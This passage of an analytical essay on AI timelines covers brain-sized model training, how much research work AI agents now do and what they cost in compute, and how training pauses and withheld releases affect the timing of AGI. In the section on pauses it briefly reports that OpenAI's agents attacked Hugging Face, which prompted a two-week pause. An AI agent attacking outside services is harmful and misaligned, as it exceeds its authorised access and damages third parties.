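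Better methods could also make a brain-sized model possible sooner. Nesov's compute budget for 2027 is almost enough to train the version with 30x sparsity and scarce data, so the main obstacles that year are making high sparsity work well and running the finished model fast enough. AI researchers might help with both. They would do much less for the version with 8x sparsity, because it needs more compute than Nesov expects before 2029, and they can't build data centers or finish Nvidia's Kyber rack.

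AI's contribution to this kind of work is still uneven. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though part of that improvement may come from researchers giving the agents different tasks. The agents succeeded at only 35% of attempts to launch training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. Those are the skills a company would need to make a huge model practical.

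The agents have begun to contribute ideas to pretraining, the stage where developers choose a model's size. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they worked out some of the main ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. One said that his idea only started to work well after Codex suggested a change.

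However, agents use chips that a company could otherwise spend on training. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 each. For every 1,000 researchers, that comes to at least $3.3 million a day, or around $1 billion a year. This is much less than the $13 billion it would cost to train a brain-sized model with 30x sparsity on Blackwell chips, but median use rose 62% in one month. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. If companies agree with them, some of the compute for larger models may go to agents instead.

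### Training pauses and withheld releases

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were short compared with the uncertainty about when a brain-sized model might be trained. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. It had planned to release that model in October. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 18 November, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer for a new model.

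OpenAI's use of the affected chips may matter more. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. According to the September edition of *Research acceleration*, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Other models received about 85% of the computing power Astra had lost, and the total barely changed.

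A rule that applied only to the largest models could have a similar effect. Companies would build a brain-sized model later, but they could use the chips to improve smaller models or run more experiments. AGI might then come from a smaller model with little delay. If AGI requires a brain-sized model, the rule would delay AGI by as long as it delayed that model. OpenAI's data cover only reinforcement learning over a few weeks, so they don't show whether companies could redirect the compute for a very large pretraining run as easily.

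An industry-wide pause would delay both. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR was studying Anthropic's faster progress when he made this appeal.

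The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and its November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Nesov's projection assumes that companies keep training models as large as their hardware allows. If every company stopped for a year, both sets of dates would be about a year later, and a brain-sized model would still arrive after the automated researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027.
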